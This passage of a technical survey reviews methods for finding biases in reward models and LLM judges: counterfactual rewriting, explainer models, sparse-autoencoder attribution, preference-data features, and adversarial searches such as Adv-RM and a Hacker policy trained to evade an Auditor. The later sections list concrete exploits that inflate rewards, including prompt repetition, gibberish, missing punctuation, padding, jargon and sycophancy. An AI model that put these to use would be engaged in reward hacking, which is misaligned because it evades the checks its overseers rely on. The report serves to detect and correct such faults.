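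For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing", the idea that good behaviour excuses later bad behaviour, passed because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, which is only two or three extra errors. The model's error rate on the original pairs, measured again in each round, varied between 36.6% and 37.1%, so in a later round the same result would have tied with the baseline.

A rough calculation shows how much noise to expect. Suppose rewriting changes the verdict on a fifth of the pairs, equally often in each direction. The standard error of the change is then $\sqrt{0.2/620}$, or about 1.8 points, and a worthless candidate passes almost half the time. By this standard, most of Qwen3-8B's biases are not noise, since 12 of the 14 raised its error rate by at least 3.8 points. (One of the 14 is length, which was in the library from the start.)

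The reported effect was measured on the same JudgeBench pairs used to select the biases. This inflates the average because candidates that scored low by chance were already removed. Under the same assumptions, candidates with no real effect that passed selection would show an average rise of about 1.4 points. Selection therefore can't account for most of the 6.9 points, though measuring the accepted biases on fresh pairs would give a more reliable figure.

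A larger uncertainty is whether the named bias caused the rise. The teacher is instructed to make each rewrite clear, logical and persuasive, whatever the bias, so a strong model may make any wrong answer more convincing. The obvious control is to have the teacher rewrite the same answers without naming a bias, but Lai and colleagues don't report one.

The results for Qwen3-8B give mixed evidence on whether rewriting alone raises the error rate. "Numerical bias" means making or favouring calculation errors, which is hard to add to an answer whose final result has to stay the same. It still raised the error rate by 4.2 points, as one would expect if rewriting alone were enough. But moral licensing and "stereotype bias" raised it by less than a point, so rewriting doesn't always have much effect. Perhaps the teacher changed very little when the bias was irrelevant to the question.

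The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are harder to interpret. It was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to guessing, yet it has the longest list of biases, including preferences for both simple and complex explanations and for both concise and elaborate answers. A model could have opposite preferences on different questions, but opposite biases would also pass the test if the rises in error came from chance or from rewriting in general. Lai and colleagues suggest that stronger models have fewer detectable biases, but a weak judge model also makes more errors for the teacher to explain.

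Lai and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is that the teacher sometimes corrected the bad answer by accident. They had a language model compare the final answers, and the bad answer matched the good one in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones, so accidental corrections could explain at most about two points of the rise.

The other explanation is length. The teacher was instructed to keep the length roughly constant, but on RewardBench the rewritten answers were almost a third longer. Lai and colleagues cut them back to the original length and measured the error rates again.

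| Judge model | Original answers | Rewritten for various biases | Rewritten, then cut | Lengthened on purpose, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% | 29.9% |

They conclude that length is not the main cause, since the error rate stays above the original after the answers are cut. But cutting removes roughly nine-tenths of the rise in errors. It also removes the ends of answers, which probably makes them less convincing, so the cut versions understate the effect of the other changes. Length could therefore explain anything from a modest share of the rise to most of it.

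The names of the biases also warrant some caution. The teacher is prompted to say whether a "cognitive bias" caused each error, and many of its answers come from psychology. For example, it labelled Mistral-7B with "speciesism" because the model expressed doubt that a pufferfish was fit for public office. The prompt also includes length bias as an example of a finished answer. When Lai and colleagues started the library with five social biases instead of the usual seven, the loop reported length bias in all three judge models they tried, but the definition repeated the prompt's example word for word, so this is poor evidence that the loop can find length bias unaided.

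That experiment found almost no social biases. Lai and colleagues suggest that judge models are largely unaffected by them, but the test set may explain the result. A candidate bias passes only if it causes errors on questions about facts, logic, mathematics or code, where a gendered pronoun or an ethnic name is unlikely to matter.

### Training an explainer on changes in reward

A reward model can't explain its errors, so He and colleagues train a separate language model to explain them. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses, with the higher-scored one marked, and lists short descriptions of what might have led to the higher score. The paper calls these descriptions mechanisms, but they are what this report calls attributes.

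The explainer, a model with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, first learns to imitate descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several sets of attributes for each of 4,000 further pairs, and counterfactual edits test which proposals the reward model's scores confirm.

A language model first checks that the higher-scored response has the attribute and that the other lacks it or has much less of it. It also picks out the phrases that show this. A rewriter then edits both responses around those phrases. It adds the attribute to the lower-scored response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower the reward. An attribute passes only if both edits change the reward as expected.

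For each pair, the successful attributes form a preferred set $M^+$, and an equal number of the others form a rejected set $M^-$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^+\mid X)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^+\mid X)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^-\mid X)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^-\mid X)}\right]\right).$$

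Here $X$ is the prompt with its two responses, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability that the explainer writes a set, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the same probability before this stage, and $\beta$ is 0.1. This is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with the change in log probability replacing the reward. Training makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions like those that passed both edits.

One published example shows why it helps to edit both responses in a pair. A user asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed attribute is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored response is muddled and partly suggests that cattle have wings. When the rewriter opens it with "No—cattle cannot fly", the reward rises from 0.30 to 3.03, but this edit also supplies a clear correct answer, which the original lacked. In the higher-scored response, the rewriter moves the correct answer from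 the beginning to the end, and the reward falls from 7.06 to 5.75. The second edit comes closer to testing the attribute alone, and its effect is about half as large.

He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three attributes for each. The table gives the share of attributes for which both edits succeeded with the smallest explainer, Qwen3-4B. The fixed-list method is an earlier technique that chooses from predefined attributes.

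| Reward model | Fixed-list method | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.05% | 35.57% | 32.33% | 48.44% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 23.10% | 35.00% | 27.14% | 41.43% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.22% | 38.11% | 37.96% | 42.86% |

Training on the reward model's reactions clearly helps, but the 13-point lead over GPT-4o on FsfairX is the largest of the three, and the lead on RM-Mistral-7B is about 5 points. Repeating the training on RM-Mistral-7B with three random seeds gave success rates between 42.9% and 44.5%, so the gain isn't due to one lucky seed. Descriptions also became more informative. After DPO, a language model that saw only an attribute and the two responses identified the one FsfairX scored higher 92% of the time, up from 74% before.

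The success rates themselves are harder to interpret. Any change in the expected direction counts, even a tiny one. If edits moved the reward at random, both edits would succeed a quarter of the time. The true baseline is probably higher, because almost any edit to a response with an unusually high or low score is likely to move the score back toward the average. Testing edits that introduced an irrelevant attribute would have given a proper baseline. The comparison with GPT-4o is still fair, since its attributes were tested the same way on the same pairs.

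Each success is also based on one edit in each direction by one rewriter. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a single edit depended heavily on the rewriter, so many successes could become failures with a different rewriter. This is a bigger problem for deciding whether a particular attribute is a bias than for training, where errors partly average out over thousands of pairs.

### Six suspects from 50 pairs

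Reward models often favour attributes that are real merits. He and colleagues grouped the explanations for 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B into 15 general tendencies, which included answering the question directly and correcting false premises. To find biases, they took 50 pairs and kept an attribute only if it passed both edits and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining attributes, leaving six for RM-Mistral-7B.

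| Suspect attribute | What it involves | Closest precedent in the explainer's training |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Saying the same thing at greater length | Pairs that exploit length |
| Polished prestige style | Formal or technical wording that sounds expert | Pairs that exploit jargon |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeating the user's details or feelings to seem thorough and empathetic | Pairs that exploit sycophancy, in part |
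| Scope broadening | Adding related uses that nobody asked about | Pairs that exploit length or vagueness, in part |
| Assertive decisiveness | More definite wording than the content justifies | "Confidence", named in GPT-4o's prompt |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Precise ranges or caveats that make an answer seem well calibrated | None close |

These are only suspected biases because the evidence is indirect. If a reward model's preference between two responses differs from people's, something in the response it prefers may have received too much reward, but not necessarily the attribute the explainer named. For example, a response could give well-judged uncertainty ranges and still lose with people because of a factual error. He and colleagues don't ask people or a reference judge to compare versions with and without each attribute, so they have no equivalent of Wang and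 colleagues' judge win rate $J(A)$. They rely largely on GPT-5.5 to decide what counts as superficial.

The sample is also small. If the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of the 50 pairs, and the explainer gave three attributes for each with a 45% success rate, about 17 attributes would have reached the final filter. Six categories from 17 attributes are reasonable hypotheses, but they don't show how common or strong each bias is.

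The table's last column matters for the claim that the explainer finds biases without predefined categories, because about a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from two collections of known reward hacks. One is the set of counterfactual pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which covers length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The other, PreferenceHack, comes from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025). Its text portion pairs correct answers with wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini has made longer, turned into structured formats such as numbered lists, or given a more positive tone. GPT-4o's prompt for writing the first descriptions also listed possible shortcuts, including length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation.

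Five of the six suspected biases therefore have at least a partial precedent in the training material. This doesn't prove that the explainer proposed them because of its training. Reward models often favour length and jargon, so an explainer without this training might have found the same biases. The known hacks may even have helped it learn to notice superficial differences in general. The sixth, quantified uncertainty, is some evidence that the explainer can go beyond its training examples, although the word "confidence" in the prompt may have suggested it.

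The training may well still narrow the search. Feedback from the reward model can correct false descriptions much more easily than it can add missing ones, because DPO only compares descriptions that the explainer has already proposed after imitating GPT-4o. If the explainer never proposes a certain kind of attribute, no edit tests it and the explainer gets no signal to look for it.

He and colleagues do not report training a version of the explainer without the known hacks. A direct test would be to remove every example and mention of one bias, such as jargon, retrain the explainer, and check whether it still identifies jargon as a bias in a reward model known to favour it. Without such a test, verbosity padding and prestige style are poor choices for a fresh test set, especially for a debiasing method that used Bharadwaj and colleagues' data. Scope broadening and quantified uncertainty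 are better candidates, provided a reference judge confirms that they make responses worse or no better.

### What each system needs

BiasScope has the strictest requirements for its target model, because the judge has to explain its choices in words. Its discovery step therefore doesn't work on an ordinary reward model, which outputs only scores. Its validation step would, since scores are enough to show which answer the model prefers. Even when a judge can explain its choices, the explanations may not reveal what caused them. For example, a model that responded to odd spacing might still cite accuracy and completeness. BiasScope also needs labelled pairs, both to identify errors and to test the candidate biases.

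Training RewardExplainer requires only responses, their scores, a rewriter and a teacher model. Labels are needed only when He and colleagues separate suspected biases from merits. These labels record general preferences, which are noisier than JudgeBench's right and wrong answers but also cover style and tone, which have no correct answer. Wang and colleagues need no labelled pairs at either stage, but they rely on a reference judge throughout the search.

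The two methods also require computation at different stages. For each candidate, BiasScope rewrites 620 answers and runs the judge model on all of them. RewardExplainer requires thousands of edits up front, and He and colleagues train a separate explainer for each reward model. A trained explainer can then describe a new pair in a single pass, which makes it practical to screen large collections of responses. Both teams also retrained models on the biases they found, and Lai and colleagues used ten of theirs to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro.

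Both systems depend on differences that already occur in their pairs or that their rewriters introduce. RewardExplainer could not describe the triple spacing that Wang and colleagues found unless one response in a pair happened to contain it. The summary of general tendencies by He and colleagues also discards patterns specific to one domain, so it could leave out the triple-spacing bias, whose direction depends on the topic, even if the explainer had noticed it.

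## Attribution studies of features in activations and preference data

With the tools described so far, a language model names an attribute, and an experiment then checks whether the reward responds to it. In attribution studies, researchers first break a reward model's internal activations, or the preference data behind it, into many components called features, and compute how much each one contributes to the reward or predicts annotators' choices. A person or a language model then reads the texts where a feature is strong and describes it in words. Such a study could in principle find a bias that no language model would propose, provided one of the features captures it and is described correctly.

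### Splitting an activation into features

As a reward model reads a text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, the activation. The individual numbers seldom mean anything on their own, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $d$, it computes

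$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The entry $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$. Some versions replace the fixed $K$ with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$ on the total strength of the features. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recurring thing, such as a topic, a tone or a stock phrase.

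### A reward model whose score is a sum of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, around such a dictionary. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary text, cut a Llama-3 language model off at its middle layer, attached the frozen encoder there, and put a linear head on top. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is

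$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

so the gap between two responses splits exactly into one term per feature, $w_i(z_i-z_i')$. Here is an invented case with three active features.

| Feature | Weight | Strength in response A | Strength in response B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a calculation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Insults the reader | −0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Invites further questions | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 | +0.9 |

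A reward model gives response A a score of 1.9 and response B a score of 0.8. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this gap of 1.1 predicts that annotators choose A 75% of the time. Attribution traces most of the gap to a closing pleasantry, without anyone having to suspect pleasantries beforehand.

To name SARM's features, the researchers ran the model on a separate preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe them. The features labelled "harmful actions and advice" and "derogatory and offensive" have negative weights. "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of the three passages printed for it reads "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to polite sign-offs as well as to ethics, its positive weight may partly be a bias, much like the reward that Wang and colleagues measured for "Hope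 this helps!". Settling this would require tests on edited responses. Zhang, Shi and colleagues wanted a transparent reward model and weren't searching for biases, and the features they discuss all have weights of the expected sign. A search for biases would look for features that have a positive weight but that people dislike.

They tested their control over the model by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for other responses, including bad responses to the same prompts. This is partly true by construction, since changing a weight has no effect where its feature is inactive. But the result does show that the feature is active mostly on the kind of response its label describes.

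The transparency does not appear to reduce accuracy much. The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model, and fell to 68.4 when random numbers replaced the trained encoder. But the method explains only reward models built this way. Even *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also builds a reward model from sparse features, puts a small neural network between the features and the score, so a feature's contribution can depend on which others are present. An ordinary reward model has many more layers between its features and the score.

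### Tracing features through an ordinary reward model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) studied an ordinary open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference dataset. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 32,000 features on each of six layers and examined the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest gaps in reward.

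The direct way to rank features is to set each one to zero and see how the reward changes, but 32,000 features would need 32,000 sets of runs. They estimated the changes first with attribution patching, a linear approximation:

$$R\big|_{z_i=0}-R\;\approx\;-z_i\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_i}.$$

If the reward has a slope of −0.6 with respect to a feature of strength 2, removing the feature should raise the reward by about 1.2. Since the slope can change as the feature's strength falls to zero, the researchers evaluated it at four points. They then removed the 300 most important features one at a time and measured the actual change, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test every feature.

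Several of the leading features look undesirable. One is active when the assistant writes "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others penalise parts of a web address, such as the "://" after "https". Another group instead rewards an exchange of "Thank you" and "No problem!", and a further group rewards the assistant for admitting it was wrong and the user was right.

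Removing a feature shows that the reward model uses it, but not that the feature's description is correct. To test the descriptions, Riggs wrote short responses by hand. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, that answer scored −7.19, below an irrelevant sentence about Paris and a "yo mama" joke. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement of France's capital raised the reward. So did having the assistant concede an error it hadn't made, which also worked on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. These tests amount to a very small set of counterfactual pairs, judged by Riggs's common sense. Two features that were active on film titles and famous names had large effects on the reward, but Riggs could not find edits that exploited them.

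The features also explained only part of each effect. Removing the three features for conceding an error lowered the reward of the edited responses, but not to the level of the originals. Removing the five strongest web-address features also left a gap between edited and original responses. Another feature may respond to the same text, or the dictionary may lack the features that account for the rest.

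A reader then searched the training data for two of the phrases. Among pairs where only one response contained "https://", that response lost 940 times and won 199 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 losses and 165 wins. The penalty on web addresses therefore has an obvious source in the data, while the penalty on admitting ignorance grew from a much weaker pattern. The reader also pointed out that the hand-written responses were unlike anything in that data. The reward model might score normal text more sensibly, in which case the edits are better evidence that it is fragile than that it follows a crude rule. Riggs also considered the model a poor one, trained on inconsistent data, so its particular biases are weak evidence about current reward models.

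### Safety features and the pairs that teach them

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use features to find influential training pairs. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the total strengths of feature $i$ over the chosen and the rejected responses, its score is

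$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C},$$

where the constant $C$, the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ over all features, stops rare features from getting extreme scores. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.33 if $C$ is 200. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and 32 with the highest rating remained. (On 500 random features, its ratings matched people's exactly more than 80% of the time.)

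Each training pair then gets a score for how strongly these 32 features favour its chosen response. To test the scores, the researchers reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives these models' accuracy on two parts of the original RewardBench with 5% of labels reversed.

| Pairs reversed | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
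| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Picked by gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Picked by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identify pairs that affect safety accuracy and little else. On the smaller model, reversing the pairs selected by GPT-4o-mini's direct scores left safety at 91.9 and lowered chat to 76.8, so the features carry information that those scores did not. Using the features to improve the training data had a less impressive effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2, while removing random pairs left it between 91.2 and 93.0.

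These experiments show what a new reward model learns from the data. They are weaker evidence about what the original one rewards, because $s_i$ measures how a feature differs between chosen and rejected responses and doesn't involve the reward. A feature with a high score could have no effect on the reward if the layers above the autoencoder don't use it. Shi and colleagues directly tested one feature, which GPT-4o had described as refusing harmful activities and promoting peace. Multiplying its strength by five raised the reward of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs.

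The labels need the same caution. The top-ranked feature is more active in chosen responses, yet GPT-4o describes it as content that engages in or promotes harmful and discriminatory material. Another feature, listed among the unsafe ones, is described by both GPT-4o and a person as being about avoiding harm. Someone who read only these descriptions would get the direction wrong. Perhaps these features respond to the subject of harm, whether a response promotes it or avoids it. The method still works because GPT-4o's rating scale gives unsafe content and refusals the same top mark, and the direction comes from $s_i$.

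*SAFER* would also need changes before it could serve as a discovery tool, because its rating step removes patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses but are unrelated to safety. A search for unanticipated biases should keep those patterns.

### Features of the preference data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) decomposes preference data without a reward model. The researchers convert both responses in a pair to text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtract one from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features per dataset and about four active per pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs where a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the two responses. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature unless the results correlate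 significantly with its actual strengths. This tests each description more strictly than SARM or *SAFER* tests its labels.

The last step estimates whether annotators favour the feature, using the regression

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Controlling for length keeps the best-known preference from crowding out the others. Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results, with the change in how often a response wins when it has the feature.

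| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
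| Reddit | Gives anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points | 18% |

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF, so mixing these datasets trains a reward model on contradictory signals.

Together, the features predict annotators' choices with an average AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.672. Guessing would score 0.5, and a reward model trained on the same data reaches 0.766. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive ones. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful.

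A preference in the data is not necessarily a reward model bias. Annotators may be right to have it, in which case a reward model should learn it. The reward model may also fail to learn it, or learn something broader. For example, most of the annotators who disliked sustainability place themselves at the political centre or left, and Movva and colleagues think that they were rejecting an irrelevant digression. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise sustainability even where the user asks about it, which would be a bias, but nobody has yet tested for this. The regression is also only correlational. As the researchers note, a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices, so the correlation is a reason to test the reward model but cannot replace the test.

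For two features, there is evidence from both the preference data and a reward model trained on it. The first is a dislike of expressed uncertainty. Annotators disfavour it in HH-RLHF, and Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model, which was trained on that dataset, penalises "I don't know". The second is a dislike of refusals on LMArena, where the response pairs that show this feature often contain a correct refusal and an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on LMArena data chose the safe response in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety items, where guessing would give 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the feature, a reward model trained on the modified data reached 46.2%, and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. The original reward model had clearly learned the preference from the data. The preference counts as a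 bias because the benchmark's labels, which serve as the reference, disagree with the users' votes.

### Attributes fixed beforehand

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tests a reward model's sensitivity to 15 attributes chosen in advance, so it doesn't discover new ones. The attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, assertiveness, complexity and verbosity, came partly from earlier work and partly from a language model's suggestions. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and rewrites around them to make the higher-scored response worse or the lower-scored one better. The researchers then record whether the reward model's preference flips. In their example, a student wants advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its reward but leaves it the winner, while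 making it encourage cheating reverses the preference. The share of flips over many pairs indicates how sensitive the reward model is to each attribute.

Flips are a rough measure because they depend on how far apart the two responses' rewards were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by 2 points won't flip a pair separated by 3, but a drop of 0.2 will flip a pair separated by 0.1. Sensitivity to an edit also doesn't prove bias, since the reward ought to fall if GPT-4o has made the response less correct. And the method can't find biases outside the fifteen attributes it tests, however many comparisons it makes. *BiasReducer* is also limited to predefined attributes. It learns a direction in the reward model's hidden representation for each one, and edits the linear head along the directions that matter for a given dataset.

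### What a dictionary leaves out

Sparse dictionaries aren't restricted to a list of named features, but they can still miss biases. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations without regard to reward. A pattern that is rare in its training text, or that changes the activation only slightly, can therefore be missing from the dictionary even if it strongly affects the reward model's score. Riggs and Brinkmann's autoencoders were also worse in the later layers, which are closest to the score. Riggs suggested training future ones to preserve differences in reward as well. Movva and colleagues use text embeddings, which are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct, so their method would miss a tendency to choose confident wrong answers in mathematics. With 32 features per dataset, it would probably miss triple spacing too.

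A practical objection to these methods is that they may be unnecessary. A commenter asked Riggs whether his method beats reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common, and testing the guess by editing, which the commenter said was already normal practice at AI companies. Riggs conceded that he had low expectations of his current version as an unguided search over a large dataset. Wang and colleagues, whose tool automates the reading and guessing, report that their first attempts with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful. The best evidence for feature-based methods comes from preference data. Movva and colleagues found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which prompts a language model to write down the principles behind a set of preferences. Their findings included the unsafe preferences in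 LMArena, which the prompting method had missed.

Riggs defended a more modest use, which is to compare the active features before and after an edit to find unintended changes in features that affect the reward. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may also delete its final full stop, and the reward may respond to that. The comparison could also expose cases that the double rewrite of Reber and colleagues cannot correct, such as advice added to a bare refusal, if the dictionary contains a feature for refusals.

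## Adversarial search for responses that a reward model overrates

The tools described so far require a person or language model to describe a pattern before anyone can test it. In adversarial search, an algorithm first uses the reward model's scores to look for individual responses that score too high, and the pattern is described afterwards. The search can therefore find faults that no proposer would think to suggest. Because most high-scoring responses are good, it also needs evidence that a response is bad, and its results depend heavily on where that evidence comes from.

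### Responses that divide two reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores well and a second reward model $R_2$ scores badly. The low score from $R_2$ is the evidence that $R_1$ overrates the response.

The policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. For each prompt $x$, the threshold $T(x)$ is the average reward that the target gives to this model's normal responses. Both reward models' scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response $y$ then earns the policy

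$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. After training, a filter keeps a response only if it passes the threshold and its value of $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses.

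The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so the second model's score counts for far more than the target's. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A response that scores 1.5 with the target and 1.0 with the second model gets a reward of 1.5 − 10 = −8.5. One that scores 0.3 with the target and −2.0 with the second model gets 0.3 + 20 = 20.3. Training therefore favours text that the second model scores very low and the target scores slightly above average, rather than the text that the target scores highest.

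### How often the attack succeeds

An attack succeeds if the target ranks the policy's response above another response and the reference judge ranks it below. This can happen by chance when the two responses are similar, so Bukharin and colleagues also use a stricter test in their synthetic experiments. The target must score the response above average, while the judge's score must be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average for normal responses, which is roughly the worst 2.5% if the scores follow a bell curve.

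In these experiments a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, stood in for people. It labelled the training data for two smaller reward models, which differed only in the order of their training data. One was the target and the other was the second model. The table gives success rates on 128 test prompts.

| Attack | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words for synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
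| Rewriting in another style, such as Shakespearean English (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Using a response to a different prompt (RRM) | 0% | 0% |
| Training a policy on the target's reward for three times the best number of steps | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The first three are weak competitors. TextFooler and StyleAdv try to preserve a text's meaning, so they seldom make it much worse, and RRM is a way of augmenting training data. The fourth, the overtrained policy, is more informative because it resembles what happens in RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues found that it mostly wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Their criteria exclude these quirks as failed attacks, but Wang and colleagues designed their search to keep this kind of bias.

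With the full method, 92.9% of attacks on the training prompts passed the strict test. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the unequal weights, and zero without the threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models of the time. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced which response, judged about 50 pairs per method. Two language models also judged the pairs, and their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the responses was reversed.

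| Reward model | Fault found | Success, judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B | Best other attack, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long response | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper's claim of success rates over 80% roughly matches the human judgements. Llama 405B is the exception in the table, confirming only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool language model judges too. This judge and this target also both come from the Llama family, which may matter. Anyone relying on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that Llama-Nemotron 70B was fairly robust.

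The search found one main fault in each reward model. An attack developed against one model had little or no effect on the others, so a list of one model's faults doesn't help much in checking another.

### When disagreement is a sign of poor quality

Adv-RM assumes that a response is probably bad if two reward models disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the synthetic setting by measuring the correlation between disagreement and the large reward model's score. It was −0.05 for the starting model's ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attack policy's responses.

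A plausible explanation is that two reward models trained on the same labels differ a little on every response, mostly because of noise. A large difference suggests that the response is unlike the training data and that at least one model's score is unreliable. The attack also accounts for part of the stronger correlation, because it searches only for disagreements where the second model gives the low score.

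Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures but not for ranking ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement throughout policy training, as some earlier methods do, may mostly add noise. Relying on disagreement also limits what the search can discover. For example, a compliment that raises the reward by 0.4 would hardly register as a disagreement, even if a policy could add one to every response.

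Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by both reward models produces no disagreement. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why Adv-RM does less well on sycophancy and on code that games its tests. They replace the second reward model with an Auditor, a small classifier that uses the target reward model's internal activations to estimate whether a response is genuinely good. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores without being detected by the Auditor, which is repeatedly retrained on the Hacker's latest responses.

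The results only modestly support the claim that this is a better search. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RLHF gave a sycophancy rate of 67.6%. Retraining the reward model on Adv-RM's responses reduced it to 47.6%, and retraining on the Hacker's reduced it to 43.1%. The full method reached 36.4%, but it also uses the Auditor to cut suspicious rewards during policy training, so the extra improvement isn't evidence about the search. All three test cases (sycophancy, length and code gaming) were already well known.

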